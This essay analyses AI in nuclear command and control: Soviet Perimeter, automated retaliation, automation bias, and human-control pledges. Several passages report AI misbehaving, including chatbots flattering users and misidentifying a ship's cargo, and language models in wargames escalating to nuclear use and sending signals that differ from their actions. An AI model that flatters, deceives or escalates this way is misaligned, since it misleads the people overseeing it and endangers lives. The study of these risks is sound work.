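Most NC3 systems support both conventional and nuclear operations, according to a 2015 statement by the US Government Accountability Office that Saltini and colleagues quote. ISPAN plans both conventional and nuclear strikes, according to AFCEA's *Collaboration Enables Strategic Missions*. Strategic Command took on conventional long-range strike in the early 2000s and needed software that could handle any type of weapon.

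Conventional and nuclear staffs are also working more closely together. Cotton's testimony describes a two-year test in which Strategic Command, seven other commands and the armed services are working out how to combine conventional and nuclear operations. If one of those commands used AI to choose the conventional targets in a combined option, the AI's output would shape a nuclear plan, even though no AI had handled the nuclear part.

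The intelligence behind both kinds of planning also overlaps. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database that still listed the Minab school as a naval facility, and GovCIO Media reports that Strategic Command relies on data that agency collects. An outdated record could therefore plausibly reach nuclear planners too, although the reporting on Minab does not mention nuclear targets.

Public evidence shows only these shared parts, not that Maven has proposed a nuclear target or sends its results to ISPAN. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of Maven was fully operational. NATO also has a nuclear role, but that does not mean Maven plays any part in it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* goes further and calls AI's role in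 nuclear operations "an emerging reality". It may be right about the direction, but its examples, Ukraine and Iran, are both conventional wars and do not document AI being used in nuclear operations.

The government barred Anthropic from military work in 2026. Klare and *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, both attribute the company's break with the Pentagon to its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Neither account of the dispute mentions nuclear missions, so it does not help show whether AI is used to choose nuclear targets or advise commanders.

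Nuclear planning also works differently from the campaign in Iran. Planners have months to prepare the standard options, and many of the targets, such as silos, do not move, so planners don't need a thousand new suggestions a day. Slow work can still miss an error like the one at Minab, where the record of the school was wrong for years and several reviews failed to correct it. More time helps only if someone uses it to look for new evidence. The lessons from Iran apply best to adaptive planning, which is closer to Maven's work because staff would have to find moving targets and compare new options quickly.

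AI could also raise nuclear risks without being used in nuclear planning. More than 2,000 of the targets struck in Iran were command-and-control sites. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but in a war with China or Russia, some sites of this kind might also control nuclear forces. An AI system for conventional targeting that ranked them highly because of their importance could lead commanders to destroy part of an adversary's nuclear command system. The adversary might then think that a nuclear attack was coming.

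### Would it help to predict the enemy's reaction?

Peters (2026), of the conservative US think tank the Heritage Foundation, wants AI to reduce a similar danger. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, he opposes letting AI choose targets or courses of action. He wants planners to use models of Chinese leaders, their aims and their forces to estimate how China would react to different US strikes. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent for no response, 10 per cent for a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent for one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be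 irresponsible not to use it.

It is hard to find out whether it can. The example implies a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear response. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this figure was too high, analysts would need about 24 similar strikes without a nuclear response, and no such strikes have occurred. They could test the model on smaller crises, but a model that predicted those well might still fail in a nuclear one. Human experts' estimates are no easier to verify, but a commander can question the experts about their reasons and is less likely to mistake their estimates for measurements.

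Peters also cites a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts, and he agrees that no computer should make that decision. A model that uses nuclear weapons too readily when it plays a leader may also predict too often that real leaders will use them.

The case for faster planning is stronger. If staff could prepare a limited option in minutes, the president would not have to choose between a large prepared strike and a long wait. Leaders could spend the hours saved on discussion, and Cotton testified that one aim of modernising NC3 is to give the president more "decision space". But leaders might not use the time that way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI could leave so little time that people would have to rely on it to keep up, and doubts that human control would then mean much. More options could also make nuclear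 use more likely if one of them looked small and safe enough to try.

Some other uses are easier to check. An officer can compare a report on the readiness of US forces with what the units say. A list of possible Chinese reactions could also be useful without percentages, because it might include one the planners had missed, and they could judge for themselves whether it was plausible.

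## Has any state let a machine launch nuclear weapons?

There is no public evidence that any state has let a machine launch nuclear weapons without a person taking part in the decision. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", a backup system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether it had a fully automatic mode. The best written evidence suggests it did not, and that someone in a bunker still had to send the order. Two American writers have since proposed an automated system for the United States. Survey experiments suggest that automation could make some nuclear threats modestly more effective.

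### What Perimeter was for

According to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Soviet Union planned from the late 1960s to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough for a safe launch on warning. But retaliating after an attack meant sending launch orders while nuclear explosions were destroying command posts and cables.

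Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed a technical committee of the Soviet missile forces, calculated that only 2 per cent of the missiles could be launched after a full-scale attack. Two research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. Kalashnikov blamed poor communications, including a single military cable between Moscow and the Far East. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) includes his account among dozens collected from former Soviet officials after the Cold War.

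Perimeter used rockets that carried radio transmitters. These "command missiles" stood in hardened silos. Once in flight, they would send the launch order directly to the nuclear missiles, which could then take off without any action by their local crews. The United States had similar rockets for sending launch orders.

Podvig reconstructs the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The warning system reports a possible attack. The top political and military leaders confer and send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes it able to.
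2. The General Staff, the military's central command, waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders are still alive, they can order a launch or decide against it.
3. If they are not, a reserve command post may give the order. It must first confirm the explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
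4. The command missiles carry the order to the silos.

Leaders could send the preliminary command on uncertain evidence because it was not a launch order. Perimeter itself relied on fixed rules and did not require machine learning. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors combined with a check on whether the link to the leadership still worked.

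### Did a person have to give the order?

The accounts differ on the third step. Two of Hines's witnesses said the system could work without anyone in the reserve post. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, and Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, described sensors that would fire the command missiles after detecting the light, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions. Both said the leaders would switch this trigger on only in a crisis.

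Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of a leading missile institute, said he had helped to design the trigger but that the military leadership rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Andrian Danilevich, a former adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said the Soviets had stopped developing such triggers because they judged them too dangerous and unreliable. Hines concluded that the command missiles very probably existed, but that it was unclear whether the automatic trigger ever entered service. All this testimony dates from years after the events. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the analysts who worked on the interviews recognised that memories become distorted over time.

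A Soviet document from 1985 is better evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the passage. Belyakov probably would not have written this if such a system had already been in service. Kataev apparently worked in the same department, which makes his version harder to accept. Perimeter went on combat duty that same year, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), which calls it "partially automatic". If that description is right, Perimeter was probably not the system Belyakov wanted.

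Podvig concludes from the documents that the Soviet system never operated in an automatic mode, and that someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation. But he says outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had. They may have been free to hold back, or had orders to send the launch command as soon as the conditions were met. If they had such orders, a human would have been in the loop but would have had little to decide.

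Popular accounts tend to emphasise either the computer's role or the human's. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, describes a central computer that monitors for evidence of an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises reporting that one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button makes the decision, and that the system is still in operation. Schwartz and Horowitz say more cautiously that it may be active in some form. Podvig expects that the basic procedure has survived, although Russian doctrine since 2020 also mentions the option of launching on warning.

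### Poseidon steers itself, but does it decide?

Russia's Poseidon, which Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, often comes up alongside Perimeter. It is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal target. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia is developing to get around missile defences.

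Poseidon must navigate by itself because most radio signals barely penetrate seawater. Its software has to hold course and depth for thousands of kilometres, much as a cruise missile's does over a shorter distance. This doesn't require the software to decide whether to attack, and as far as the public record shows, people would make that decision before launch, as they do with a ballistic missile.

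The main difference is the length of the journey. At 100 kilometres an hour, a torpedo would need more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres. The war could end before it arrived, and the torpedo would still carry out its order unless Russia could reliably recall it. Poseidon would resemble an automatic Dead Hand only if Russia sent it to wait at sea with instructions to strike when, for example, a regular signal from Moscow stopped. There is no public evidence of such a plan.

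### The case for automated retaliation

After a devastating nuclear attack, retaliation can't save the country that was hit. It would kill millions more people and could bring further strikes on the survivors, so a leader who was still alive might decide against it. An attacker who expects this has less to fear. If a machine will retaliate anyway, the attacker can't count on the leader holding back.

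The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the underlying point with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

Automated retaliation might also make leaders less likely to fire early. Leaders who believe that their own deaths would prevent retaliation have a reason to launch within minutes of a warning, even if it might be false. If they trust a backup system, they can wait for proof of an attack. This is probably the best argument for something like Perimeter, and Podvig confirms that the Soviet procedure gave leaders the option of waiting. But a working backup with a human crew in the reserve post could have given them the same benefit.

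The best-known American proposal for automating a nuclear response came from Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin in 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving so little time to respond that an attack might disable US command before a president could act. The United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). US policy instead favours human control. In a 2025 defence law cited by Hays, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

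The proposal is also harder to carry out than Perimeter was. A system that waits for explosions needs only fairly simple sensors, but one that must respond before the first warheads land has to recognise an attack from warning data. The United States has less need for such a system, because its submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike. Someone would still have to order them to launch, but several presidents addressed this by giving military commanders authority to launch in certain circumstances.

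### Does automation make a threat more effective?

Political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a more aggressive use of automation. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. All participants first read a vague version of the threat, then an explicit one in which Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the explicit threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

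The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 members of the British public. About half read one explicit version, and the rest read the other. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. It left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, had 117 British members of parliament (MPs), who each read both explicit versions in random order.

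| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| People were less willing to cross the line | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

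In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of those who read the other version. That difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten MPs. The MPs' average moved by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

The MPs became more willing to back down even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. They also suggest that MPs may have found backing down easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented automated system.

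Making the threat explicit also accounted for much of the effect. In the first survey, 35 per cent of participants thought nuclear use likely after the vague threat, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit one. Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence on automation "somewhat inconsistent", and they oppose building such systems.

The experiments provide evidence about an attempt to intimidate NATO during an invasion, but little about Lowther and McGiffin's case, in which the machine would retaliate for a nuclear attack. A threat to retaliate is much easier to believe even without automation, so automation can add less to its credibility.

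### False alarms and the power to stop

The system in the Estonia scenario would react to warning data, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war, with nobody to question it as Stanislav Petrov questioned the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983. Defenders of automation can reply that Perimeter's conditions included actual nuclear explosions, so a false satellite alarm could not have met them.

That reply is strong but incomplete, because one event could meet all of Perimeter's conditions. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or by terrorists, might destroy the leadership and the General Staff's command post. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have assumed a single explosion was accidental and chosen not to retaliate. An automatic trigger would allow for that choice only if its designers had planned for it. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set off the trigger,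 Korobushin answered only that the system was off except in a crisis. But a false trigger would be most dangerous in a crisis, when each side already expects an attack.

An override would let leaders correct such a mistake, but it would also weaken the threat. The steering-wheel argument depends on the driver being unable to change course, whereas an adversary who knows about an override can hope that someone will use it. A duty crew is a compromise between allowing correction and keeping the threat credible, since it can refuse an order that makes no sense but might also refuse a genuine one.

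### Bluffing and hacking

An automatic system can deter only an adversary who knows about it, so Belyakov's note specified that the Soviet Union should notify the adversary. But according to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to the United States. While Perimeter was secret, it could not deter an attacker, though it could reassure Soviet leaders that someone would retaliate for them.

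Announcing a system is not enough either, because any government could pretend to have one. The claim is also harder to believe because leaders are usually reluctant to give up control, and showing the software to an adversary would reveal its weaknesses. MPs in the experiment put the chance of nuclear use far below 100%, even though they had read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

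Schwartz and Horowitz reply that partial belief may be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that NATO leaders see a 40 per cent chance that Putin himself would strike and a 90 per cent chance that a real automated system would. If they think the system is only 30 per cent likely to exist, their overall estimate of the chance of a strike still rises from 40 to 55 per cent (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40). A government that wanted to intimidate others might therefore prefer to bluff, because a bluff could bring some of the benefit without the danger.

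Hackers could feed an automated nuclear system false data to make it launch, or disable it so that it failed when needed. Disconnecting it from the internet would help but would not be enough, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility showed. If an adversary believed it could switch the system off, the system would no longer deter it. And if the system did fail during an attack, there might be no retaliation, because leaders who trusted it had delayed their own response.

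## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, but there is no public estimate of how often a nuclear warning crew or a president's advisers would. The evidence comes from accidents, experiments and war games, most of them far removed from nuclear command. It suggests that a person is a useful check only if they have enough time and some information that did not come through the machine, both of which could be scarce in a nuclear alert.

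### How a person can decide and still be steered

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss what it fails to flag. An officer might act on a false alarm even though another screen contradicts it, or overlook a real missile because the software raised no alarm. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

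In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile attacking the battery, and the soldiers had about a minute to make the final decision. British investigators noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The software would probably have reclassified the jet if the soldiers had waited, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real (British accident report, cited in Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

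A summary can also influence a decision by leaving out uncertainty. Suppose an analyst reports that a missile may be fuelling, based on one image taken through thin cloud. A program that condenses 40 such notes into a page might write only "missile fuelling". The commander would still make the decision, but without knowing that the analyst was unsure. Human staff drop caveats too, though a commander can ask them what they left out.

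Chatbots can make this worse because they tend to flatter and agree with users. A Princeton paper described by Defense One (2026) found that this tendency gave users false confidence and reinforced what they already believed. An analyst who suspects a ship may therefore get an answer that seems to confirm the suspicion.

Time pressure limits how much anyone can check. In Blair's reconstruction of a US launch decision, the head of Strategic Command has about a minute to brief the president, which is enough time to read out an assessment but not to check how it was reached. Software can create the same pressure in slower work by producing more reports to check. Six analysts each working ten hours a day can spend 36 minutes on each of 100 daily reports. If software raises the number to 1,000, they have less than four minutes for each.

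Several reports can also look like independent confirmation when they all rest on one source. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers put the chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts at 1 per cent, and that a report of such parts is ten times as likely if they are on board as if they are not. One report raises the chance to about 9 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to about 91 per cent. But if all three repeat the same chatbot's answer, the chance is still about 9 per cent. An officer who can't see where the reports came from could easily confuse the two situations.

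### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the error on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the extract from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

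According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the Special Operations Command analyst used AI twice. The analyst first queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made them look like ordinary intelligence work. Shanahan had warned a year earlier that unlabeled machine-written summaries could enter nuclear planning. This report was for a conventional operation, but officials seem to have learned only late that AI had helped write it.

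It remains unclear which chatbot the analyst used and what the analyst asked it. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link or drawn a wrong conclusion from an ambiguous manifest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while CNN's text attributes it to the chatbot. Both could be right if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions.

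It is also unclear why the officials looked again. If someone always checks the underlying intelligence before a boarding, the safeguard worked, although very late. If one officer happened to have a doubt, the outcome depended partly on luck. Either way, people caught the error by checking the evidence behind the report, much as officers did during the 1979 false alarm.

One error that people caught is not enough to estimate how many they missed. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the episode and to find out whether there were other serious, undisclosed failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

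One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and a boarding would have led to war only after several more decisions. The reporting does not connect the episode to nuclear command. Still, the episode shows how a chatbot's answer can pass through several people and prompt military action against a nuclear-armed state.

### Experiments on automation bias

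Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants judged whether aircraft in images belonged to their own side or an adversary. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, described as highly competent or less so, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn compared how readily people changed their answers.

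People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

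This pattern raises the worry that a short introductory course could make officers trust AI too much. The experiment can't show what a course would do, because it trained no one and only compared people who already differed in their knowledge. The participants were also members of the public doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy, which trains Army officers, with the general public. The military group had a more accurate view of what AI could do and was less prone to automation bias. The paper calls this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk.

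That is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will simply defer to a machine, but weaker evidence about training, because people at the academy also differ from the public in age, education and choice of career. They had also not spent months on night shifts with a system that was nearly always right, conditions in which a crew might be most likely to stop checking. The paper adds that senior leaders' decisions about how their organisation uses AI can cause harm, as can automation bias. The people preparing to board the Chinese ship were acting on a report that their own organisation had circulated, and they may never have seen the chatbot's output.

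Chatbots may also be harder to resist than a one-word label on a picture, because they give fluent reasons for their answers. Defense One reports that researchers at Wharton, a US business school, found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the output. Users relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Defense One also quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 partly because of that kind of intuition.

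### Language models as wartime leaders

Other researchers have put language models in the leader's place. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models of the time run eight invented countries in simplified conflicts, and several of the models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the scenario was framed.

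Payne's own simulation is much longer and uses newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the two players led rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model was told.

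This study is the source of Peters's figure that models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne adds that strategic nuclear attacks, the largest kind, were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models, but won six of its eight games with a time limit. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a time limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. There were few games, but the results suggest that tests without a deadline could give a misleading picture of how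 a model behaves with one. This may be the most relevant finding for nuclear command, where leaders might have only minutes to decide.

The 95 per cent figure is harder to interpret. The rules always produced a winner, and 86 per cent of games ended in a knockout, so compromise had less value than it might in a real crisis. One of the two countries had a leader described as risk-tolerant, and the simulated accidents also pushed towards escalation. No human leaders played the same games for comparison. Payne warns that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

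Results for particular models also become outdated quickly, and AI companies have since released newer ones. A benchmark helps because researchers can repeat its fixed set of tests on each new model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers a wider range of choices than Payne's game, with scenarios on proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

### From leader to adviser

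War games of this kind test a model as the decision-maker, but US commanders say they want AI to inform their own decisions. The effect of advice depends on who receives it, and a president might well reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. A model that escalates when it plays a leader might still be accurate at a different task, such as summarising intelligence reports.

But the games reveal habits that could matter in an adviser. In one passage, a model considered whether the mismatch between an opponent's words and actions showed deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and concluded that "we should assume the former". In Payne's game, an accident could also cause such a mismatch. The same sentence in an intelligence summary would push the reader towards the hostile interpretation, even if the summary recommended no action.

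A better test would give the same crisis to several teams of officers, some with AI and some without. In some runs, researchers would deliberately have the AI give wrong advice. They could then measure how often the teams noticed the error and whether they became more aggressive. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests team-based laboratory experiments as a next step for studying harm that starts with an organisation's decisions.

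### People make mistakes too

The fair comparison is with people who work without AI, who also make serious mistakes. Officers get tired and frightened, and they can misread a report or see what they expect to see. Another officer in Petrov's place might have believed the computer. Sources cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said people were also at fault in the Minab school strike.

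Good software could also help people find errors. A tool that traced every claim in an intelligence report to its origin could have shown officers that the case against the Chinese ship rested on one chatbot's interpretation of the evidence. Another could search for harmless explanations of a missile warning and list the evidence that would confirm or rule out each one. In a crisis that lasts days, a tool like this might give leaders a reason to wait for better information.

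Software that only raises doubts about whether an attack is real is safer than software that recommends an attack, because its mistakes can't directly cause a launch. But a false doubt about a real attack could delay the response until the land-based missiles were destroyed. That risk is probably worth taking for a country with submarines that would survive a first strike, though a country whose forces are easier to destroy might disagree.

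These are reasons to test such tools, but they don't show that the tools already work. Users still need to be able to disagree with a tool, because if it wrongly dismissed a real warning, automation bias could lead them to dismiss the warning too.

### What would help people catch more errors

**Showing uncertainty.** A report could state how confident its writer is, how old the evidence is, how many independent sources support each claim and which parts a machine wrote. If the report on the Chinese ship had included this information, officers might have questioned it before aircraft took off. Percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that events rated at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Engineers can check calibration for common events, such as false tracks in missile warning, but not for nuclear attacks.

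The person who checks a machine's conclusion needs evidence that the machine has not processed. A second chatbot that reads the same manifest is a poor substitute, because an ambiguous entry could mislead both. It may also help if officers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as participants did in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, so that they notice when the two disagree. These checks take extra time and staff, so they suit intelligence work and crisis planning better than the last minutes of a missile alert.

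Crews need practice in rejecting a machine's advice as well as in acting on it. Exercises could include false alarms that look convincing and real attacks that the software misses. If the alarm in every exercise were false, crews might learn to reject real warnings.

A reviewer can make a system worse by overruling correct answers, so tests need to cover the person and the machine together. The table uses invented figures for 100 yes-or-no assessments, of which the machine gets 90 right.

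| What the reviewer does | Machine's errors corrected | Correct answers overruled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Doubts the machine too often | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 86 |
| Doubts it selectively | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 93 |

A reviewer who doubts the machine too much catches as many of its errors as a selective reviewer does, but only the selective reviewer improves on the machine. An error total also treats all errors as equally serious, so testers would need to count false reports of attack separately.

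Testers could measure how well a crew catches errors by planting some in its work. If a crew caught 59 planted errors in a row, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one in 20 errors of that kind. A crew could complete this test over several months, which makes it far more practical than trying to prove a one-in-a-million failure rate. But planted errors could reach live systems, as exercise data did in 1979, and crews who expect tests might dismiss a real attack as another test.

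All of these remedies depend on organisations applying them consistently. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But Schuler, citing CNN, reports that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone has checked it.

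## What have governments promised about human control, and could anyone check?

The United States has promised jointly with China, and separately with the United Kingdom and France, to keep people in control of nuclear use. The promise with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the one with the United Kingdom and France also covers the warning and advice behind that decision. Nobody can enforce either promise, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a government is keeping its word. Most proposals therefore ask governments to say more precisely what they mean and to examine their own systems.

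### From a working paper to a summit statement

In August 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They did so in a joint working paper for the NPT Review Conference, where the treaty's members meet about every five years to assess how well it is working. A working paper states the position of the governments that submit it, creates no legal duty and does not need the other members' agreement. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 used much the same language and applied it to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

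In May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, said he would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, as The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reports. China made one on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...", wording that appears in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The statement does not legally bind either president's successors, and Biden left office two months later.

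Russia has joined neither statement. According to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, India told a UN committee in October 2025 that human judgment and oversight are essential in the military use of AI. India's statement was about military AI in general and included no specific promise about nuclear weapons.

### What US law adds

Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 puts part of the promise into law. The provision, which Hays cites, states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. For example, a computer would violate that principle if it sent the launch order because it calculated that the president would have wanted to retaliate. But the provision is a statement of policy, and the word "should" leaves the Pentagon a lot of room to interpret it.

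A 2023 bill in Congress, which did not pass, would have been stricter. It would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control. A spending ban gives auditors spending to trace even when the system itself is secret.

The Pentagon restated its commitment to human control in February 2026. This suggests that the policy has remained in place after a change of president, but the Pentagon can revise it without a vote in Congress.

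### Which steps each wording covers

If a machine-learning model took over the warning assessment at minute four of Blair's timeline, the president would still decide, so this would be consistent with the US-China statement. But it would probably break the 2022 promise unless a person also had some control over the assessment, because the assessment is clearly critical to informing the president.

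| Commitment | Warning and advice | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Assumes that leaders decide | Covered if "critical" |
| United States and China, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, clause on human action | Not mentioned | Assumes that the president decides | Covered |

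The 2022 wording is the most useful of the three, but two of its terms, "critical" and "involvement", are vague. A government could argue that even a filter that hid rejected missile tracks from the crew is not critical, because officers still assess what it lets through. "Involvement" could mean that an officer questions the model's conclusion or only forwards it. The promise also requires control, but the three governments have not published a test for control or involvement.

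These gaps matter more as AI enters the work that comes before a decision. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to analyse and interpret large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not say that AI interprets missile warnings, but if it did, the US-China statement would not cover that use.

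The narrower wording has some advantages. It is much easier to tell whether a person made the decision than whether people kept control of everything that informed it. The wording also leaves governments freer to use AI for intelligence and planning, which may be why Washington and Beijing could agree on it. Agreement on the easiest point could lead to a broader agreement, but the Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

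### What the General Assembly demanded

In July 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command. The resolution was the General Assembly's first attempt to address these risks, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated.

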